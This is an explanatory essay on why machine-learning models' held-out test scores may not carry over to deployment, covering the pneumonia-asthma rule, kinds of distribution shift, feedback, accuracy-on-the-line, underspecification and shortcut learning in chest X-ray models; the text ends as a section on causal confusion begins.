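# Whether a model's test behaviour carries over to deployment, under distribution shift and feedback from its own actions

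## What a held-out test measures and what deployment changes

Developers fit a machine-learning model to a set of training cases and then score it on *matched data*, which are test cases drawn at random from the same source and kept out of training. After release, the model is used on cases from other places and later years. People also act on its outputs, and their actions can change which cases come next and how those cases turn out. How far a good score on matched data carries over to these conditions is an old question. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace it to 1961, when the physician Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere.

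### The pneumonia model

The best-known illustration also comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a Pittsburgh project called Cost-Effective Health Care looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its data covered 14,199 adults treated as inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods of predicting from patients' findings on admission whether they would die in hospital. The methods included neural networks, logistic regression (a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted risk factors) and a program that learned if-then rules. They trained the methods on a random 70% of the patients (9,847) and tested them on the other 4,352.

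*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains that the rule learner generated many plausible rules from the training set, and a second program picked the subset that made the least costly errors. One rule classed patients under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen was above a set level. A stranger rule, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the rest, became public twenty years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

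Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule at its next meeting. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatic people watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. This explanation rests on clinical judgement, since none of the 46 variables in the study recorded what treatment a patient received. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they reanalysed the 1989 database in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors, they found 20% lower odds of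 death with a history of asthma. The odds were also more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

Matched test data could not have shown that the rule rating asthmatic patients low-risk was dangerous. The random split put asthmatic patients into both the training and test sets, and the same hospitals had given both groups the same prompt care. Asthmatic patients in the test set therefore died less often too. A model scored better if it rated them low-risk, and a larger test set drawn the same way would only have strengthened the evidence for the rule.

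The researchers, however, wanted to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. A low predicted risk would have been a reason to send an asthmatic patient home, away from the care that had made the risk low. More of these patients would then have died, and using the rule would have made it false. The researchers never tried this on patients. They set aside the neural networks, their most accurate models, because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. They preferred logistic regression, in which a person could read and correct the weight for asthma.

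Lasko and colleagues dispute that the model was at fault. The researchers had trained it to predict survival under usual inpatient care, then proposed using it to predict survival without inpatient care. Ambrosino and colleagues had acknowledged that using any model trained only on inpatients in this way assumes that patients with very low mortality in hospital would do no worse at home. They planned to test this assumption in a further study that included outpatients, and Cooper and colleagues called for careful validation, preferably by randomised trial. Caruana similarly says that an insurer setting prices would want to keep the asthma rule, because it makes mortality forecasts more accurate, while a hospital deciding on admissions would want to remove it.

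I find it hard to fault either side here.

The stated assumption alone showed that the test did not account for home treatment, and the readable rule showed which patients would be harmed if the assumption was wrong.

### What a random split licenses

The *training distribution* is the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. A random split lets us estimate a model's accuracy on this population in the same way that an opinion poll estimates public opinion. If the test cases are independent random draws and the model had no access to them during training, the estimate is the share it gets right, and the sample size determines the margin of error.

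Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 held-out cases right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n the number of cases. Here it is about 0.22 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin, about ±0.4 points, so the accuracy on the training distribution very probably lies between 94.6% and 95.4%. That margin doesn't apply to any other population. The model could have the same test results whether its accuracy at a new hospital was 94% or 60%.

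The same arithmetic applies to the pneumonia study. The clinicians wanted a model whose "low risk" label would be right about 99% of the time. One set of rules reported by Ambrosino and colleagues met that standard. It labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. Allowing only for chance, the true death rate for such patients could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.6%. This is a useful estimate for patients treated in hospital, but it doesn't limit how high the death rate could be if the same patients were at home.

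Even the narrow claim depends on keeping information about the test cases out of training. Lasko and colleagues list ways it can leak in. The developers of CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, at first split their data by image when they should have split it by patient, so images of one person could end up in both the training and test sets. The pneumonia study also had a small leak, which Cooper and colleagues disclosed. Earlier researchers had used all 14,199 patients, including the test cases, to choose the candidate variables for the logistic regression.

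### Kinds of shift

The *deployment distribution* is the population of cases the model is used on, and *distribution shift* is any difference between it and the training distribution. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between the input (what the model receives) and the label (the right answer) has changed.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. An app that names garden birds might be trained on hobbyists' sharp photographs and then receive blurred ones from phones. The right answer for a blurred photograph of a robin is still "robin", but the app's training included few pictures like these.

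*Label shift* means that the answers become more or less common, while the same kinds of input still go with each answer. A symptom checker fitted in summer will be used on far more influenza cases in January. Influenza still causes the same fever and cough, but a given cough is now more likely to mean influenza, so the checker's probabilities for influenza are too low. Lasko and colleagues note that differences in disease prevalence are easy to correct for, at least in simple linear models.

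With *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes. Emails announcing that a parcel is waiting might come mostly from shops when a spam filter is trained, and mostly from fraudsters two years later. The asthma rule is another example, because a patient with the same findings on admission has a different chance of dying once the care changes.

Real shifts are often mixtures, and some benchmarks classify them by where the cases come from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under shift, distinguishes entirely new sources, such as a hospital or wildlife camera absent from training, from familiar sources whose proportions change, so that a group with few training cases may come to matter much more. An average can hide the second problem. In the satellite-image dataset, a model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of test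 images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa. The collection cannot show how common such drops are, because its datasets were selected for shifts that substantially reduced performance. The paper also lists several datasets in which shift did not have this effect, including one on object recognition for driving across different locations.

Some apparent shifts are changes in how the outcome is defined. According to Lasko and colleagues, a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of hospital record systems, scored worse in an outside evaluation at least partly because the evaluators had defined sepsis more carefully. In such a case the patients may be much the same, but the two scores are based on different definitions of the condition.

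### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All these shifts could happen even if nobody used the model's outputs. *Feedback*, by contrast, is change that the model's own outputs cause in the cases or outcomes it encounters. A test's design determines whether it can detect feedback.

*Open-loop evaluation* scores a model's outputs on recorded cases that those outputs cannot alter. For a driving model, the tester plays back a recorded journey and compares the model's steering with the human driver's at each moment. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next frame still shows the road from where the human kept the car. In *closed-loop evaluation*, run in a simulator or in the world, the outputs determine what the model meets next. The same steering error now moves the car left, and the model must steer from a position that careful human drivers rarely occupied and that its training data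 may hardly contain. Similarly, a tester can score a chatbot's single replies to a stored conversation, or have a person answer each reply and see how the conversation develops.

The pneumonia test was open-loop. The outcomes of the 4,352 patients were already settled when the models made their predictions, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care. The randomised trial that Cooper and colleagues preferred would have closed the loop by letting predictions influence care. Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. A simulator reproduces only the consequences its builders thought to include, and a trial exposes real patients to the model's mistakes.

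### Three parts of the gap

These distinctions make it possible to divide the difference between a test score and deployed performance into parts. Let f stand for the model, and let R stand for its error rate, with a mark to show where the errors are counted:

- R̂ is the error rate on the held-out test cases, the only one of the four that the test observes.
- R_P is the error rate across the whole training distribution, P.
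- R_Q is the error rate across Q, the cases that would arrive after release if nobody acted on the model's outputs.
- R_D(f) is the error rate across D(f), the cases and outcomes that arise when people do act on them. The f in brackets is there because a different model would produce different cases.

The gap is then a sum:

R_D(f) − R̂ = (R_P − R̂) + (R_Q − R_P) + (R_D(f) − R_Q)

| Part | Name | In the pneumonia case | How to measure or reduce it |
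|---|---|---|---|
| R_P − R̂ | Sampling error | The luck of which 4,352 patients fell into the test set | Add more test cases from the same source |
| R_Q − R_P | Shift that would occur anyway | Later years, other hospitals, and patients whom doctors already treat at home | Score the model on fresh cases while hiding its outputs |
| R_D(f) − R_Q | Feedback | Asthmatic patients who go home because of their low scores | Act on the outputs for some cases and compare them with the rest |

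The equation holds for any model because the middle terms cancel. Suppose a model errs on 5.0% of its test cases, 5.2% of cases from the training distribution, 8.0% of next year's cases with its outputs hidden, and 7.0% of cases in actual use. The 2.0-point gap between test and use consists of 0.2 from sampling, 2.8 from shift and −1.0 from feedback. A bigger test set reduces only the sampling part. The total gap can also be small when large parts offset one another.

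Q becomes hard to observe once the model is in use, because people act on its outputs unless someone sets aside a comparison group in which they don't. More errors in use also don't necessarily mean more harm. If a model predicts that a patient will die, and doctors respond with treatment that saves her, the prediction counts as an error. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, use the term "prediction paradox" for the general problem that predictions used to guide treatment change the practice they were based on, and so may invalidate themselves. They find the same danger in QRISK3, a British model that family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins against heart disease. Some of the people in its data who looked low-risk may have stayed healthy because they later began treatment, so a low score does not show that a similar person would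 be safe without treatment.

### Transferability and the five views

Much of the later argument draws on Lipton's discussion of "transferability" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He observes that researchers usually split their data at random and judge a model's ability to generalise by the gap between its training and test performance. People can also transfer skills to unfamiliar situations, and models are already used in settings that require this ability. Some of these settings change on their own. In others, using the model may alter the setting and invalidate its predictions, and he cites the asthma case as an example. He also includes adversarial settings such as credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their ratings by requesting higher credit limits without spending more.

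Lipton lists all this among the reasons why people ask for models they can interpret. He argues that they do so when good performance on a test set doesn't reflect the real consequences of deployment. His diagnosis is persuasive, but it doesn't directly follow that interpretability is the remedy. The asthma rule is true of past patients, and a reader needs to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that using the rule for triage would make it false. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is more cautious about the case, saying that the aggressive treatment "presumably" explains the pattern and that triage "might" remove it. It also adds a simpler example, in which every orange object in a dataset is a basketball. A classifier that labels all orange things as basketballs would do well on held-out images from that dataset, but would mislabel an orange.

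There are five views on how far to rely on a held-out test. The view most favourable to ordinary testing is that scores on matched data are a usable guide, since models that do better on them tend to do better elsewhere too. Some researchers hold that models with equal scores can have learned different rules, and so may behave quite differently once the cases change. Others emphasise feedback, because a deployed model changes the data it will meet, and no fixed set of recorded cases can fully stand in for its use. A fourth group wants people to examine a model's reasons before release, as the Pittsburgh team did with its rules, because the reasons can reveal a failure that the score does not show. A fifth view is that a model should be tried under deployment conditions, with limited consequences at first, because the effects of using it can be learned only through use.

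## The view that scores on matched data are a usable guide

Someone choosing between two models often needs to know which will do better after release, more than how accurate either will be. A test on matched data may identify the better model even if both do worse in use than on the test. The main evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can run hundreds of models on newly collected images.

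### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from Flickr, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of tiny pictures. Researchers spent about a decade tuning models to score well on the same test images from each, which raised suspicion that the scores no longer meant much. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could to build new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

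Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, though. AlexNet came 64th on both tests. The former leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

Later models generally lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they were built after the most tuning had been done. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Chance could not explain the drop either, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

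Recht and colleagues suspect that their new images were slightly harder. They paid workers to judge whether each photograph showed its intended object, and used the judgements to build three versions of the ImageNet test. In one version, workers accepted the average photograph 93% of the time, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. In the version closest to the original, the acceptance rate was 73% and models scored 11.8 points lower. All the photographs came from the same pool, and the team had checked the labels. A detail of data cleaning moved accuracy by 14 points, yet in all three versions a model's old score predicted its new one well.

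### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to recent neural networks, and scored each on both matched and shifted data. The shifts included rebuilt test sets, pictures from a different collection with the same labels, artificial fog, household objects under altered lighting, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

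They plotted each model as a point, with its matched accuracy on one axis and its shifted accuracy on the other. The points lay closest to a straight line after a *probit transform*, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A gain from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while a gain from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in difficulty. The transform replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. With Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the line is

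Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(matched accuracy)

Here a moves the whole line up or down, and b sets how much of a gain on matched data carries over.

For example, suppose a = −0.31 and b = 0.95. A model with 80% matched accuracy has a transformed score of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.95 and subtracting 0.31 gives 0.49, which converts back to an accuracy of 68.8%. A model with 90% matched accuracy ends at 81.8% by the same steps. Both models do worse under the shift, but the better one's lead grows from 10 points to 13.

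These values are close to real ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the line to 50 ImageNet models on the rebuilt test and obtained a = −0.309 and b = 0.946. Given the old scores of the leading model and AlexNet, that line predicts new scores of 72.2% and 43.9%. Recht and colleagues had measured 72.2% and 44.0%.

R² measures how closely such a line fits, as the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. But there was no clear line for tumour slides from a new hospital.

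Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the probit transform in reverse. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Moving from a test with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² to one with μ₂ and σ₂² then gives exactly the line above, with

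a = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1) and b = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Harder images lower every classifier's score but can't change the ranking, because each classifier has a single level of skill. This argument depends on the same images being hard for every classifier.

### The WILDS datasets

The satellite, wildlife and tumour images come from WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues. Its ten datasets cover a much wider range of work than naming objects in photographs:

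| Task | What changes | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify genetic changes from cell images | New laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Predict how molecules behave in biological tests | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
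| Find wheat heads in field photographs | New places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Detect toxic online comments | Worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Predict star ratings from product reviews | New reviewers, tenth percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
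| Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The rows use different scales. For example, wealth estimates are scored by correlation and several other rows by accuracy. For comments and reviews, the score without shift is an average over everyone, so the gap shows how unevenly the model performs across people.

Koh and colleagues also separated the effect of shift from the difficulty of the new cases, which the rebuilt ImageNet test could not do. For each of the cell-image, wheat and two satellite tasks, they trained a second model on data that included the new conditions and tested it under those conditions. It did much better than the model trained without them, so the new cases were not simply harder.

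They then tried three training methods designed to cope with shift. These clearly helped only on the toxic-comment task, where the best method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%. On most of the other tasks, ordinary training did as well or better. This supports the practical side of the view, since working on ordinary accuracy was at least as good a way to improve accuracy under shift as most of the specialised methods.

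### Effective robustness and pretraining

A model can do well under shift just because it is good at the task. To separate this from any special resistance to shift, Miller and colleagues use *effective robustness*, a term they credit to earlier work by Taori and colleagues. It is the distance of a model above the line:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(matched accuracy))

On the illustrative line, a model with 80% matched accuracy should score 68.8% under shift. If it scores 73%, its effective robustness is 4.2 points.

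Effective robustness needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a less accurate model can have more of it. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. Suppose the illustrative 90% model sorts images into ten classes and guesses at random half the time. Its matched accuracy falls to 50% and its shifted accuracy to 45.9%. The line predicts 37.8% shifted accuracy for a model with 50% matched accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of about 8 points.

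*Pretraining*, which means training a model on a broad dataset before adapting it to the task, sometimes moves a model off the line that relates scores on matched data to scores on shifted data. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on each task. On satellite images and rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests, these networks scored higher on both kinds of data but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints helped with camera angles missing from the wildlife training set, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

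The results also depended on how much the task's own training data had shaped the model. ImageNet networks that labelled CIFAR-10 pictures without further training were nearly as accurate on the rebuilt test as on the old one. Two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, were slightly above the ordinary line when used in the same way. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from patterns a model learns that are specific to its training set. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during further training.

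Someone choosing a model can use matched scores to rank models that lie on the same line. Two models with different pretraining may lie on different lines, and then the one with the lower matched score could do better after release.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line takes correct answers for the shifted cases, and these are often expensive. A hospital has plenty of new scans, for example, but needs specialists to say what each one shows. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled cases, using how often pairs of models give the same answer. It works as follows:

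1. Take several neural networks trained for the same task, and measure their accuracy on labelled matched data.
2. For every pair, record the share of matched cases on which the two networks agree, right or wrong.
3. Record the same share on unlabelled cases from the new conditions.
4. Apply the probit transform to all these shares and fit a line from matched agreement to shifted agreement.
5. If the pairs lie close to this line, put each network's matched accuracy into it to estimate its shifted accuracy.

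The last step works because the agreement line and the accuracy line are nearly the same for neural networks. This was not true of other kinds of model, and Baek and colleagues do not fully explain why it holds for neural networks. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the agreement line had a = −0.274 and b = 0.972, with an R² of 0.993. Without using any labels from the new test, it predicts an accuracy of 74.2% for the leading ImageNet model, about two points above the true 72.2%.

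A more elaborate version also uses each network's agreement with the others. Its average error was 1.1 points on one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 1.3 on satellite images and 2.1 on rebuilt ImageNet, but 3.9 on a second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. On the tumour and wildlife datasets, where the pairs did not lie close to a line, the error was about 5 points. A poor fit in step 4 is therefore an early sign that the estimate may be unreliable.

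When the simple version is wrong, its estimates are likely to be too optimistic. On all six shifts with a close fit, the published coefficients put the agreement line above the accuracy line for any model more than about 62% accurate.

### Rankings of language models

Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, rather than on a random split of the training data. The corresponding question is therefore whether models rank in the same order on one benchmark as on another.

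Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks with a formula much like the skill-and-difficulty model above. It gives each model one capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The average R² was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but this was measured on the scores used for fitting. As a harder check, they used the capability numbers to predict how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. They fitted this relation on about 60% of the models with such data, kept the rest for validation, and report an R² of 0.85. Epoch AI, a research organisation where several of them work, now applies the method to 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

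Some of this regularity comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, while the top ten models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Benchmarks can therefore rank generations of models much more reliably than models released around the same time.

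Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks give conflicting rankings of models as released, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. In a blog post on the work, Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. This measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, 0.52 means that two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

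Agreement between benchmarks rose when every model received the same training on a benchmark's material before being tested. Within a family of models, agreement became nearly perfect, and Zhang and colleagues report that a single underlying factor then accounted for almost the whole table of scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar effect on two sets of mathematics questions. Much of the disagreement seems to reflect how familiar each model already was with a type of question. Equal preparation also makes the comparison more like the ImageNet experiments, in which most models had learned from the same training images. This preparation mainly helps developers who will adapt a model before using it. Zhang and colleagues still regard direct testing as useful for models used as released.

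Model rankings are most stable when the change in data or task is narrow. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares 29 models on translations of one knowledge test and finds a rank correlation (τ) of 0.91 to 0.94 between languages. In *SHELF* (2026), 24 text-search models ranked almost identically on two real bibliographic collections, with a correlation of 0.958. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models typically moved six or seven places between commonsense tests and the practical tasks those tests were meant to predict.

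The evidence that model rankings persist over time is clearer for images than for language. Miller and colleagues tested satellite-image models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and found a linear relationship between their accuracy on pictures from that period and their accuracy on pictures from 2016 to 2018. The language-model comparisons mostly concern different tasks, so they don't show that today's rankings would survive several years of changing use.

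### What the view claims

Miller and colleagues make a testable conjecture that for certain shifts, such as the one to the rebuilt ImageNet test, a single curve predicts the shifted accuracy of any model trained in the standard way on the original data from its accuracy on matched data, to within one percentage point. If so, the model that scores best on matched data will also be the best under shift, unless the scores are very close. The size of the drop can also be predicted by measuring a few models on the new cases or by estimating the curve from how often the models' predictions agree.

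The view doesn't claim that a model will score as well on shifted data as on matched data. The leading ImageNet model lost more than ten points, though its score was still almost exactly on the line. A hospital that needs 80% accuracy would still have to know the line, because the model that ranks first on matched data may not be accurate enough.

The view also does not extend to feedback from a model's own actions. The image experiments were all open-loop, meaning the models' predictions did not affect the data they later received, so the experiments measured only the effect of shift. Miller and colleagues' mathematical account of the line assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. That assumption is reasonable for a new camera or a later satellite picture, but not for the pneumonia model, because its low scores for asthmatic patients would have changed their care.

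## The view that equal scores can hide different learned rules

A line that predicts shifted accuracy from matched accuracy gives the same forecast for any two models with the same matched score. The forecast fails if the two models have learned rules that give different answers on new cases. Test cases from the training source may not reveal this difference.

### Four X-rays

Suppose a developer trains a model on four chest X-rays. Two come from patients with pneumonia, and both show a cloudy patch in the lung and a metal marker in the corner of the picture. The other two come from healthy patients and show neither. The rules "a cloudy patch means pneumonia" and "a marker means pneumonia" both get all four right.

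| Cloudy patch | Marker | In the data | Patch rule | Marker rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two X-rays, both pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| No | No | Two X-rays, both healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Yes | No | None | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| No | Yes | None | Healthy | Pneumonia |

A rule may give either answer for each of the two unseen combinations, so 2² = 4 rules fit the data perfectly. With a third feature that always accompanied the other two, there would be six unseen combinations and 2⁶ = 64 such rules. Ten thousand more X-rays of the two kinds already seen would not rule out any of these rules.

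Which rule the model learns then depends on something other than the data, which can be as arbitrary as the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a model's starting weights. Suppose the model's score for pneumonia is w₁ × patch + w₂ × marker, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The score should be 1 for the sick patients and 0 for the healthy ones, which happens whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Because the two features always appear together, standard training changes both weights by the same amount. If w₁ starts at 0.9 and w₂ at −0.3, each rises by 0.2, and they end at 1.1 and −0.1. If the starting values are swapped, w₁ ends at −0.1 and w₂ at 1.1. Both models are perfect on the data, but the first gives an X-ray with a patch and no marker a score of 1.1, and the second gives it −0.1.

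### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *underspecification* for when many different models fit the training and matched test data equally well. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that an infection lasts. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 a day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the two versions fit the early counts equally well. By the model's equations, though, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 1.5% in the second.

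D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training each network many times, changing little except the random seed. They checked that the resulting models scored about the same on matched data, then gave them *stress tests*, sets of cases each built to probe one requirement.

In an image experiment, researchers trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation between models of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images compared with the other models.

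The seed affected accuracy less on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. This fits the evidence that matched scores predict average accuracy well under some natural shifts. But despite their similar accuracy, a typical pair of networks gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16% on the ordinary test.

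For language, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to each of several tasks. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording settled the answer, but in which a model might rely on stereotypes about occupations instead. They measured the correlation between each model's gender bias for an occupation and the actual share of women in it. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models and had almost no relation to their accuracy on the task. High accuracy therefore did not require a strong stereotype, and developers could not use the standard test to pick the models with weaker stereotypes.

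Linear models can have this weakness too. The team also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain groups of variants together, and each model used different representatives of these groups. All the models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their ranking there was only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.135) to their ranking on participants classed as non-British in the study.

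D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it, so a developer who retrains with a new seed would need to run the tests again. They also argue that removing an unwanted rule need not reduce accuracy when other rules fit equally well. Their networks for predicting kidney injury relied on the time of day in hospital records to differing degrees. In a preliminary check, a network trained without the time stamps scored just as well on matched data.

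### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The marker in the toy example is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training distribution but may not outside it. Real X-rays contain such markers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested them on images from both sources and from Indiana.

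The networks were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the higher score seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking images by hospital system alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network within a single hospital system, where this ranking can't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. It used the metal tokens that technicians place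 beside patients, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

An experiment with controlled disease rates supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospital systems had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored higher on held-out images (0.899) but lower in Indiana (0.641).

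The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on a single hospital system did not always lose accuracy elsewhere. Performance was significantly worse at the outside hospital in three of the study's five main comparisons.

In the toy example, the shortcut and the medical rule scored equally, but here the shortcut improved the matched score, as the asthma rule did for the pneumonia model. D'Amour and colleagues treat such cases as structural failures, separate from underspecification. Retraining with another seed should reproduce a structural failure, because the shortcut improves the score, whereas models trained by an underspecified method can fail in different ways.

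Networks for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays could use even stronger shortcuts. Many early developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks using a dataset that combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from an NIH hospital. They also trained networks on a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the region around Valencia in Spain.

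Both sets of networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each set on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The drop was similar for simpler models, and for the networks when positive cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

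The team edited the X-rays to find out what the networks used. In one example, when they gave a negative X-ray the left-or-right marker from a positive one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the estimate, because positive patients in the training images tended to be positioned that way.

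Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network could use it and still pass the outside test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

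### Causal confusion

In the X-ray studies, a shortcut led to wrong labels. A model that controls something can also wrongly use a consequence of its own action as a cue to act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this problem in imitation learning, which trains a model to copy what a person did in recorded situations. *Causal confusion* occurs when the model relies on something that accompanies the person's actions without causing them.

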